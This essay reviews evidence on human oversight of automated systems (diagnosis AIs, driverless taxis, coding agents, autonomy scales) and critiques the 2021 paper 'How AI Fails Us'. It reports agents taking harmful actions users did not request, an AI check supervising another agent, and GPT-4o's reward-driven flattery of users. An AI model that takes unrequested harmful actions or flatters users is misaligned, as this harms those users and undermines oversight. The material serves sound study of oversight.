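Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They selected 74 papers from 5,126. The selected papers reported 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and gave 370 comparisons. Most of these experiments are older than today's chatbots, so the results come from an earlier generation of AI systems.

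To compare results from different tasks, they used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the alternative) / standard deviation of the scores

A positive figure means that the combination did better. Statisticians usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Combination compared with | Average g | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
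| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creative tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The machines did extend what people could do, as Shneiderman promised. But where the machine was better than the person, the two together usually did worse than the machine alone. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 69 per cent with an AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. When people classified pictures of birds with an AI that was also 73 per cent accurate, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent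 with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine.

Simple algebra shows why a final human decision costs more accuracy as machines improve. Let a be the machine's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the person spoils. Then:

combined accuracy = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

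A person and a machine together are more accurate than the machine alone only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the machine's accuracy, c is the chance that the person corrects a wrong answer, and s is the chance that the person spoils a right one. If the machine is right 73 per cent of the time, the person must be more than 2.7 times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, the person must be more than 99 times as likely.

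People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied. Only three experiments assigned each part of the task to the person or the machine, whichever did it better. The average gain in these experiments was 0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily be zero or negative. Neither explaining the machine's advice nor stating its confidence made a significant difference to performance. This counts against Shneiderman's recommendation that interfaces explain decisions, although explanations may still help an investigator after an accident or a patient who wants to challenge a decision. The analysis also leaves out tasks that a person or a machine cannot do alone, where a combination might be most useful.

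*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025) tested AMIE, a language model that Google adapted for diagnosis, on 302 difficult published cases. Two clinicians read each case and were randomly assigned to use either search engines and standard references or those tools plus AMIE. The clinicians' ten best guesses included the right diagnosis in 44.4 per cent of cases without AMIE and 51.7 per cent with it. AMIE's own guesses included it in 59.1 per cent. As in the hotel experiment, people did better with the machine's help, but not as well as the machine alone.

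Microsoft reported a much larger gap in October 2026, in a study published in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinicians who choose questions and tests, and it revises its diagnosis as results arrive. Most medical AI receives all the information at once, according to Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and the internet and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

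Microsoft did not test doctors working with the system. The physicians worked individually and without specialist colleagues, and the cases were simulations, so the study provides little evidence about patients' health or about a hospital team. References raised the physicians' score by 14 points, and it would be useful to know how much MAI-DxO would have raised it. By the algebra above, a doctor with the final say on these complex cases would need to be about five times as likely to correct the system's errors as to overturn its right answers. Microsoft's next study, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, will again compare the system with physicians' independent assessments.

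epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarizes for clinicians another study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. The summary still recommends such models only as an aid to doctors until researchers have tested them on new patients. It is sensible to be cautious about the models, but this recommendation assumes that doctors will improve on the models' answers, and the AMIE trial gives reason to doubt that.

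A hospital may have other reasons to give a doctor the final decision. A patient's goal for treatment may lead them to prefer an option with a lower chance of success, and someone has to be responsible for the decision. Both reasons would hold even if the machine always made the better diagnosis.

### Driverless taxis

Shneiderman set 2040 as the date for cars that combined high automation with high human control, and Jordan expected driverless cars to depend on something like air traffic control. So far, driverless cars have done well without high human control or a system of that kind. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at Waymo, compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians.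 Waymo later reported 91 per cent fewer serious crashes over 96 million miles, up to June 2025. The company produced both comparisons, and estimates of how people would have driven the same miles are never exact, but small errors in them could not explain so large a gap. The cars have not driven enough miles to show whether they prevent deaths, because American drivers have only a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

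This is strong evidence against the idea that a car needs a person at the controls to be safe. It counts less against the rest of Shneiderman's programme. Waymo monitors its cars closely and has remote staff, and American regulators require companies to report crashes, which resembles the independent oversight he asked for.

The remote staff became a bottleneck on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road and held up traffic. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This reduced human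 involvement, as the critics of human operators whom Bainbridge described would have wanted. It also increased the information shared between the cars and the city, as Jordan had asked for.

### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Coding agents provide the most detailed record of how people supervise machines that can act by themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (periods of work from when the agent starts to when it stops), compared with 5 per cent for people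 who had used it about ten times.

Anthropic concluded that experienced users still oversaw the system, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gave a less favourable interpretation, saying that these users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. The data fit either interpretation. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), and another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People were clearly adjusting the work, but the number of interruptions doesn't show how many dangerous actions they missed.

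People were also less involved in harder work. Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person had some part in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Only 0.8 per cent of all actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though that is still about 8,000 in a million. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic found that it tended to overestimate human involvement.

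Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code for a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. An automated check that reviews each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

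The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Bainbridge described this loss of vigilance, but it explains only part of the failure, because most testers approved the command even when they were fresh. Some may not have recognized the danger, and others may not have cared much about a test environment that wasn't their own.

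The testers added very little to the automated check. They caught only 6 commands that it had allowed, so blocking every command that either the testers or the check refused would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6 per cent. If users could overrule the check, the combination might well do worse than the check alone, because the testers approved 800 commands that it blocked.

In ordinary use, people approved 97 per cent of requests for individual actions. That figure proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless. But people rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. Plans are easier to judge than a stream of technical commands, and have more bearing on what the user wants. People seem to use their control over goals much more than their veto over single steps.

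By default, Anthropic no longer asks users to approve every action its agent takes, and software does most of the checking. The company benefits when its agent works for longer, so outsiders should repeat the experiment. Anthropic's data from real sessions are consistent with the experiment's result but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

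The automated check blocks dangerous orders, much like Shneiderman's interlocks. But it is an AI system that judges each case instead of applying a fixed rule, so the user relies on a second AI system to supervise the first. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems in use, though its experiment suggests that many people would approve the wrong ones.

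### The return of one-line scales

Researchers have begun to rank AI agents on scales much like the one Shneiderman wanted to replace. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), for example, defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement, and names each level after the user's role.

| Level | The user's role | Adjusting the work | Stopping the agent |
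|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Directs it throughout | The agent acts only on request or with approval |
| 2 | Collaborator, who shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan and the agent's output | Can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant, who gives advice and preferences | Asks the agent for changes | Can pause it but may be unable to take over |
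| 4 | Approver, who decides on risky steps | Only when the agent asks | Can refuse those steps |
| 5 | Observer, who watches | None | Has an emergency off switch |

In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1, the user searches for sources while the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, the user might leave the reading to the agent and keep the data analysis. At level 3, the agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which topics to explore further.

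The user makes the initial request at every level, so the scale mostly tracks the ability to adjust the work. It shares a weakness with the ten levels of 1978, which is that a user's involvement doesn't show how much control they have. A user may still find it easy to redirect an agent that never consults them, and may have stopped reading the requests of one that asks for approval all day. Feng and colleagues recognized that approvals at level 4 could become meaningless.

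Feng and colleagues also use a second dimension, but theirs differs from Shneiderman's because they separate an agent's autonomy from its capability. They argue that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is regardless of how capable it is. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy. This supports Shneiderman's view that people don't have to give up control as machines improve, though it leaves open whether they will use that control well. Feng and colleagues propose measuring how much user involvement an agent requires separately from how well it performs. This would measure autonomy objectively, but it still wouldn't measure which of the agent's actions the user could stop.

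Other scales divide the subject differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists some that measure the agent's performance and others that describe the agent's role or the user's. It also warns that people may rely too much on agents even at the lowest level. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) starts from four kinds of authority that a person or an AI can hold, but combines them into five levels and matches those to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's list.

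Regulators and companies have a practical reason to want a single scale: they can write a rule that applies above a certain point on it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which helps companies sort their agents by risk, adopts Feng's five levels and calls for stricter safeguards at each higher one. It cites the levels for self-driving cars as proof that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. It is much harder to base a rule on a two-dimensional chart with no units on either axis. But two agents at level 4 can carry very different risks if one edits files that its user can restore with a single command and the other sends emails that nobody can take back.

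## Intelligence as a social quality, and the charge that autonomy concentrates power

Better controls can let users undo everything an agent does, but they give users no say in what the company builds next. Siddarth and colleagues focused mainly on who makes that choice in their December 2021 paper *How AI Fails Us*, because they thought the pursuit of autonomy was giving a small number of engineers too much power.

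### Lanier and Weyl on hidden work

Glen Weyl, a Microsoft economist and one of the paper's seven authors, had made part of this case in "AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology", a March 2020 *Wired* essay he wrote with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, they argued that stories about the magical power of AI hide the millions of hours of human labour behind it. People in the West supply data in return for free online services, whereas China has a recognized industry of paid data labellers. Lanier and Weyl pointed to Taiwan, where citizens had formed a data cooperative and had more control over how others used their data.

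On this view, "AI" is one way of describing software, and a convenient one for its owners. A translation program can be said to translate or, in Donoho's terms, to recycle the work of many translators. Both descriptions fit, but the second raises the question of who pays the translators. Lanier, in *The Myth Of AI*, had compared the situation to the building of the pyramids, which served an elite in the name of a god. Vi Hart, in a 2019 essay that *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarizes, proposed "data dignity", meaning fair pay for data in a market that a few large buyers no longer dominate.

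The contrast with China is exaggerated, because American companies also pay data labellers, often through contractors in poorer countries. The essay's point about payment is sound but has little bearing on autonomy, because a machine that learned everything from people may still act without their direction afterwards, as a graduate does after years of teaching.

### Why the target was "actually existing AI"

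Siddarth and colleagues aimed their criticism at what they called "actually existing AI", meaning AI as companies funded and built it in 2021. The name echoes "actually existing socialism", a phrase that separates what socialist governments did from what socialist theory promised. They identified three commitments in the work of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory:

- **Human competition.** Progress means matching people and then surpassing them.
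- **Autonomy.** A machine shows its intelligence by working without human input or oversight.
- **Centralization.** Money and decisions pass to a small group of engineers. The authors presented this as a consequence of the other two commitments and not as something the laboratories set out to achieve.

The critics had two reasons for not attacking artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly. AGI is an end state, so the term leaves out the money, labour and computers that companies were already using. Many of them also thought AGI was too poorly defined to oppose, and feared that opposing it would make it look like a meaningful goal. They didn't object to particular techniques either. Statisticians had used neural networks for years without wanting to build a mind, and the critics thought such tools were useful when they gave people more power.

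This choice let them criticize budgets and staffing instead of speculation, but it also made centralization part of the definition, so the claim that actually existing AI centralizes power is trivially true. Showing that autonomy leads to centralization, and didn't just happen to occur alongside it in three rich companies, still requires an argument.

### The case against autonomy

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

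- Intelligence is mainly a property of social and cultural systems.
- Anyone who judges a machine by what it does alone will therefore misunderstand how it produces value.
- Machines that pursue ambitious goals autonomously tend to over-optimize whatever they measure.
- So engineers should build limited systems that are closely tied into social life.

Some of the evidence that intelligence is social comes from prehistory. Anatomically modern humans improved their stone tools very slowly while they lacked institutions for communicating and remembering things collectively. Siddarth and colleagues also cited psychologists who trace reasoning itself to social interaction. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which appeared two months later and drew on feminist theory, similarly criticized individualistic theories of thought in AI.

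They also gave mathematical evidence, saying that writing down a student's preferences over one semester's timetables would take more space than all the computers on the planet have. That is an exaggeration for ordinary timetables. A student who picks 5 courses out of 300 has about 20 billion combinations, and a ranked list of them would fit on a laptop. But no student could fill in that list, which is enough to support the argument. If nobody can fully state a goal even this small, a machine does better to keep consulting people than to work from a fixed list.

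All this gives a machine good reasons to learn from others and communicate with them, but it doesn't follow that people have to direct it. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, so it starts with much of the collective memory that early toolmakers lacked. Several agents can also divide up a task and check one another's work, and such a group would be both social and autonomous.

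The premise about value is easier to defend. Suppose a surgeon and an anaesthetist together perform five operations a day. Neither can operate safely alone, so a test of what each does unaided would score both at zero. Siddarth and colleagues thought comparisons between machines and people made this kind of mistake, and this was also their main objection to human parity as a target. But the benefits of a combination need checking task by task, because in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues gathered, people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

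### Goodhart's law with and without autonomy

The premise about over-optimization relies on Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for researchers, attributes the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities.

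For example, suppose that x of the first ten posts in someone's social media feed are angry, and that the feed gets 100 + 20x clicks a day while its benefit to the reader is 6x − x².

| Angry posts | Clicks | Benefit to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 160 | 9 |
| 6 | 220 | 0 |
| 10 | 300 | −40 |

Showing a reader up to three angry posts might alert them to real disputes, so up to that point more clicks mean more benefit. A program that maximizes clicks will go on to show ten. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found this pattern of early gains and later losses in a wide range of simulated environments. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), how bad it gets depends on the gap between the measure and the real goal. If huge errors in the measure are rarer than excellent results, the options with the highest scores are still mostly good. If huge errors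 are more common, the top scores increasingly come from errors, and further optimization becomes useless or even harmful.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from real feeds. The study recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for each user with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. The tweets it selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to political opponents, by 0.24. They also made users feel worse about their opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose. Ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see reduced the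 anger but may have shown people more views they already held.

Siddarth and colleagues said that engagement maximization on Facebook helped fuel a genocide in Myanmar. But a ranking algorithm is a poor example of the autonomy they opposed. It does not plan, has no general intelligence, and does one limited job within people's social lives, which is close to what they recommended.

A case from OpenAI is an even bigger problem for the remedy, because users' ratings, a form of public participation, helped to make ChatGPT flatter people. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the chatbot began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a training reward based on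 users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

However, the way OpenAI missed the fault supports the critics. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway because its tests and user trials looked good. This is the central worry of *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (Weyl, 2019), which argues that experts ask the public for votes, likes and survey answers but keep real conversation for one another. Designers who rely on ratings may miss the information they most need.

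Goodhart and Strathern were writing about human officials, so over-optimization does not require an autonomous machine. Autonomy can make it worse, because a machine that acts quickly and unsupervised leaves people less time to notice. The critics' remedy of placing the system among people is not enough by itself. It would work better if it specified who can object, in what form, and whether they can stop the system.

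Siddarth and colleagues anticipated a different objection, that the profit motive is to blame. They replied that clicks are a crude proxy even for profit, since they don't measure a user's lifetime value to the company. This shows that the profit motive alone doesn't explain the choice of clicks. But a company that wants profit and cannot measure it will use something easy to count, so the profit motive and the habit of optimizing probably share the blame.

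### Alignment and the brilliant dictator

Alignment researchers also study Goodhart's law, and one of their main aims is to avoid such failures. Siddarth and colleagues thought these researchers had accepted the assumption that creates the danger. They wrote that the field calls for powerful machines that don't depend on people, then names those same machines as the greatest long-term risk. They wanted AI development itself to be accountable to social norms, law and politics, because people express their values through those systems.

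Weyl argued in 2019 that if some of the information needed to do good will always escape formal description by a small community of experts, that community cannot solve alignment as it has posed the problem. He compared the task to a "genius dictator alignment problem", in which people ask how to make a brilliant dictator serve the public without asking whether they need one. He preferred to build institutions that stop any person or machine from holding so much power. He also wanted AI systems to be "legible", so that the people dealing with them could understand their goals and how they might fail.

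The comparison is a good argument against relying on alignment alone, because a machine that does what its owner wants would still be dangerous if the owner were a tyrant. It is a much weaker argument against alignment research. Nobody can write down every human value in advance, but a system can learn some of them as it goes and ask people about others. Even in a world without dictators, morphine pumps, tutors and chatbots would still have to do what people want. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, was an alignment failure in a product that people used one message at a time.

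### What the orthogonality thesis asserts

Siddarth and colleagues also rejected the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012. They listed it beside IQ as an example of treating intelligence as one general quality that applies equally to every problem.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. The same talent for logistics can serve a food bank or a smuggling ring. Bostrom thought that even an extremely intelligent machine could have counting grains of sand or making paperclips as its only final goal.

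Bostrom acknowledged that a very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He did not claim that every combination of intelligence and goals is equally likely, or that engineers can easily give a machine the goal they choose. He left open whether a fully rational being would be moral, since that question depends on a richer idea of rationality than his thesis involves. He also allowed that a superintelligent agent might reason poorly in some domains. The thesis would therefore still hold if intelligence were many separate skills, since each could serve good or bad ends.

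*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a better objection, arguing that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If so, intelligence and values may develop together, and the paperclip maximizer is unrealistic. But this is evidence about which minds are likely to arise, while Bostrom's claim is about which minds are possible. An engineer who sets a goal directly might also produce a combination of intelligence and values that evolution never would.

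*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) doubts that such goals are likely to be extreme in today's systems. It discusses a simple program that learned to collect keys in a game where only opening chests scored points. Any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. That is somewhat reassuring, but being able to explain a mistake is different from having the goal of avoiding it. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) observes that sycophancy and other faults have persisted as models have become much more capable. This doesn't show that a model could have any goal whatever, but it is evidence against the hope that greater intelligence alone will bring better goals.

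### The comparison with Soviet planning

The critics argued that pursuing autonomy leads to centralization because of how a laboratory proves its success. Siddarth and colleagues reasoned that a laboratory that wants credit for a machine that is intelligent by itself should put as many resources as possible "inside the box" and involve as few people as possible, because each extra contributor weakens the claim. A handful of people then direct an enormous amount of money.

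Their main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They said that Microsoft had invested $1 billion in its development in a single year, through a staff of about 150. That is nearly $7 million per employee, which they said was roughly what the Soviet Union invested in 1975 per employee of Gosplan, its state planning agency.

The comparison between OpenAI and Gosplan is striking but not very informative. Microsoft's $1 billion was an investment in OpenAI as a whole, and outside estimates put the computing cost of GPT-3's training run at a few million dollars. High ratios of money to staff also occur without central planning. In 2021 Norway's oil fund managed about $1.4 trillion with some 500 employees, or more than $2 billion per employee, although it mostly held small stakes in companies that others ran. Gosplan was powerful because it had authority over a whole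 economy and factories had no alternative to it, whereas OpenAI's customers could use a rival or do without.

The paper nevertheless rewrote the laboratories' mission statements in these terms. OpenAI's became a promise that "universal central planning" would benefit all of humanity. DeepMind's became a plan to master central planning first and then let the planners decide what to do with it. The substitution is fair in one respect, because in the originals too a few people would create something of immense value and the public would receive the benefits later. But OpenAI's definition of AGI doesn't specify who would own the machines or whether there would be one or millions, so "central" comes from the critics' argument, not the text.

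The paper cited Weyl's essay on the harm that planners do, which discusses the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s and the building of Brasília. In Weyl's account, Soviet leaders took too much grain because they distrusted the people who warned them, and the architects of Brasília designed a city that looked impressive from above but worked badly on the street. Historians disagree about whether Stalin meant Ukrainians to starve. If he did, better information would not have saved them, so the famine is a poor example of an expert's blind spot.

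In 2021 the blogger Scott Alexander replied that critics of planning always choose the same few disasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* lists plans that experts or officials imposed against fierce resistance and that many people now defend, including compulsory vaccination and the desegregation of American schools. Alexander also argued that formal rules can protect people from biased experts, because anyone can inspect a rule, unlike an official's intuition. These cases show that concentrated decisions sometimes turn out well, but they don't refute Weyl's demand for legibility, since a rule protects people only if they can understand it.

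### Autonomy or the cost of computing

Much of the paper's evidence of concentration concerns money and computers. It reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than elevenfold a year, while computer chips took 18 months to double in capacity, or about 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, later estimated that the computing power used in training grew nearer four- or fivefold a year. That is still far faster than chips improved, and few organizations can keep paying for it.

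GPT-3 suggests that cost concentrates power more than autonomy does. It only continued whatever text a user typed, so it had hardly any autonomy, yet the paper cites it as the most extreme case of centralization. Dozens of companies make robot vacuum cleaners, which act much more independently. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and those machines pursue no goals of their own. The critics could reply that laboratories want so much computing because they are trying to surpass people at everything. That is reasonable, but it attributes the cost to generality and competition with humans rather than to autonomy, since a model that only answers questions may cost as much to train as one that acts alone.

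Open-weight models show that autonomy is compatible with wide distribution. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, lets anyone with suitable hardware run and modify it, and cannot take it back. In 2026 the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest closed ones. They can run as autonomous agents.

But publishing a model's weights does more to spread its use than to spread the power to decide what is built next. R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they need about 671 gigabytes of memory, some 20 times what a good laptop has. Training a successor costs far more than running the existing model, and DeepSeek belongs to the founder of a hedge fund, who can stop publishing weights whenever he likes.

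The ownership of the laboratories also has causes older than the race for autonomous AI. In 2026 Larry Page and Sergey Brin still hold about half the votes at Alphabet, DeepMind's parent, through special shares that Google created for its stock market listing in 2004, ten years before it bought DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, formerly Facebook, through a similar arrangement older than its AI laboratory. OpenAI is structured differently. When it reorganized in October 2025, a non-profit foundation kept control of the board and about a quarter of the shares, and Microsoft received slightly more than a quarter. Pursuing autonomy did not produce a single form of ownership, but in each case very few people can choose the company's direction. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of dangers described by researchers, likewise links centralization to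 access to powerful systems and ownership of them.

Autonomy could still let those few people do more. The philosophical paper *Automatic Authorities* (2024) defines power over others as the ability to significantly affect their interests, options, beliefs and desires when they cannot do the same in return. Employers and governments have always needed drivers, clerks and programmers, who can refuse to cooperate. Machines that do the work without direction would make their refusal matter less. Siddarth and colleagues hinted at this when they wrote that competing with humans would be a sensible aim for a technical elite that wanted to be independent of society. The cost of computing helps explain why there are so few leading laboratories, while autonomy may determine how much their owners need other people. This argument is stronger than the one about resources inside the box, and it would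 apply even to a laboratory with thousands of staff.

### Digital plurality in practice

The critics' alternative is digital plurality, a mixture of many decentralized technologies that complement people and let them take part in setting goals. They declined to name a single correct path, on the ground that doing so would repeat the centralizing mistake. Siddarth and colleagues gave it three commitments to replace those of actually existing AI:

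- **Complementarity.** Technology should work with people and institutions instead of replacing them. Acemoglu was still arguing for this in June 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- **Participation.** People should deliberate about goals as well as help to achieve them, and those who supply data should share in decisions and profits.
- **Mutualism.** Different approaches should build on one another, and developers should measure and report how their technology affects the distribution of power.

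They considered ethics and alignment work partial steps, and compared relying on such work to diversifying the aristocracy of pre-revolutionary France. They listed Copilot, an OpenAI program that suggested code to programmers, among the tools that break with autonomy. In 2025 GitHub, the Microsoft company that sells Copilot, added an agent that can take on a task and write the code by itself, which shows that a tool that complements people can become autonomous within a few years.

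Taiwan was their most ambitious example. After students occupied its parliament in 2014, civic programmers helped create vTaiwan, a process for discussing new laws online. In a 2015 consultation on Uber, participants could agree or disagree with one another's statements or add their own, but could not reply directly. Software grouped people with similar views and highlighted statements that the opposing groups both supported. The government drew on these statements when it wrote its rules for ride services. By 2018 vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, about four-fifths of which had led to some government action.

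Siddarth and colleagues wrote that more than half of Taiwan's 24 million people had participated in vTaiwan or Join, a government site for petitions and consultations. They didn't say what counted as participating, and signing a petition takes much less effort than deliberating. vTaiwan's results also didn't bind the government, which could ignore them or choose safer topics. Still, the approach outlasted the early enthusiasm. In 2024 the government texted 200,000 randomly chosen numbers about fraudulent online advertisements, then brought together about 450 people to discuss remedies in small groups. That summer parliament passed a law that made platforms more responsible for such advertisements. This is good evidence that digital deliberation can settle a specific policy question. It is much less clear whether it could guide the development of a technology when the developers are in another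 country and have no duty to listen.

Wikipedia has done better than almost any other project of its kind. Volunteers write it, and a non-profit foundation runs it on a budget several orders of magnitude smaller than Google's. The paper cited an estimate that Wikipedia provides nearly half the value of all Google searches, but the underlying study measured how often and how prominently Wikipedia links appear in the results, which is only a rough guide to value. Although anyone can contribute, Sorin Matei and Brian Britt found that 1 per cent of editors wrote about 77 per cent of Wikipedia's content in its first ten years. Unlike in a laboratory, anyone may challenge those editors, read the record of their changes, or copy the whole encyclopedia and start their own version.

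Neither Wikipedia nor Taiwan competes with the laboratories to build general-purpose AI, and the paper acknowledged that it had no overall measure of what such projects achieve. The programme has since gained institutions. Harvard University's page on E. Glen Weyl lists him as founder of the Plurality Institute and as a research lead at Microsoft's Plural Technology Collaboratory. Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, therefore also funds work on the alternative.

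The laboratories depend on Wikipedia because language models learn from its articles. In October 2025 the foundation reported that human visits had fallen about 8 per cent in a year, and partly blamed search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly. Fewer visitors may mean fewer new editors and donors. Google has paid for faster access to articles since 2022. This is a small version of the paper's proposal that companies share their gains with the communities whose work they use.

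## Replacing workers and complementing them

When Google pays Wikipedia, it shares money it has already made. The economists among the critics wanted to intervene earlier, by steering research towards machines that make people's work more valuable, so that workers receive their share as wages. Much of the theory comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who wrote *How AI Fails Us* with six co-authors. He does not expect machines to take every job, and in June 2026 he told Fortune that people who say they will "are saying such stupid things". He was still calling for "pro-worker AI" that July in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn't Have To* (Acemoglu, 2026).

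### Tasks lost and tasks gained

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks and ask whether people or machines do each one. Displacement happens when a machine takes over a task that people used to do. Reinstatement happens when technology creates a new task that people do better than machines, as the arrival of the aeroplane created work for pilots. Both change labour's share, the part of the value of output that goes to workers:

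growth in total wages ≈ growth in the value of output + growth in labour's share

Displacement lowers the last term and reinstatement raises it. But new machines can also raise the value of output, so total wages may grow even while labour's share falls. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects on American labour demand as follows:

| Per cent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
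| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Both together | −0.01 | −0.35 |

For forty years, new tasks replaced the old ones almost exactly. Over the next thirty, displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed, leaving a cumulative loss of about 10 per cent.

Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred changes in these tasks from labour's share in each industry. After adjusting for changes in wages and the cost of capital, they counted an unexplained fall in that share as displacement and an unexplained rise as reinstatement. Anything else that lowers labour's share, such as a company gaining a monopoly, could therefore be mistaken for automation.

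Siddarth and colleagues used these results to argue that technology had developed in the wrong direction. They also cited a later estimate by the same two economists that automation accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of the rise in wage inequality. They acknowledged that the automation of this period did not use the techniques now called AI, so the figures measure the effects of earlier machines and are only suggestive about what AI might do.

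### A machine that saves 2 per cent

Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is just good enough to replace people but not much cheaper. Self-checkout tills and automated phone menus are the usual examples. Suppose that a factory makes a million lamps a year at $10 each, and that half of this cost pays 100 assembly workers $50,000 each. Two machines could do their work:

| | So-so machine | Excellent machine |
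|---|---|---|
| Cost of the machine per lamp | $4.80 | Almost nothing |
| Total cost per lamp | $9.80 | $5 |
| Assembly workers displaced | 100 | 100 |
| Saving per year | $200,000 | $5 million |
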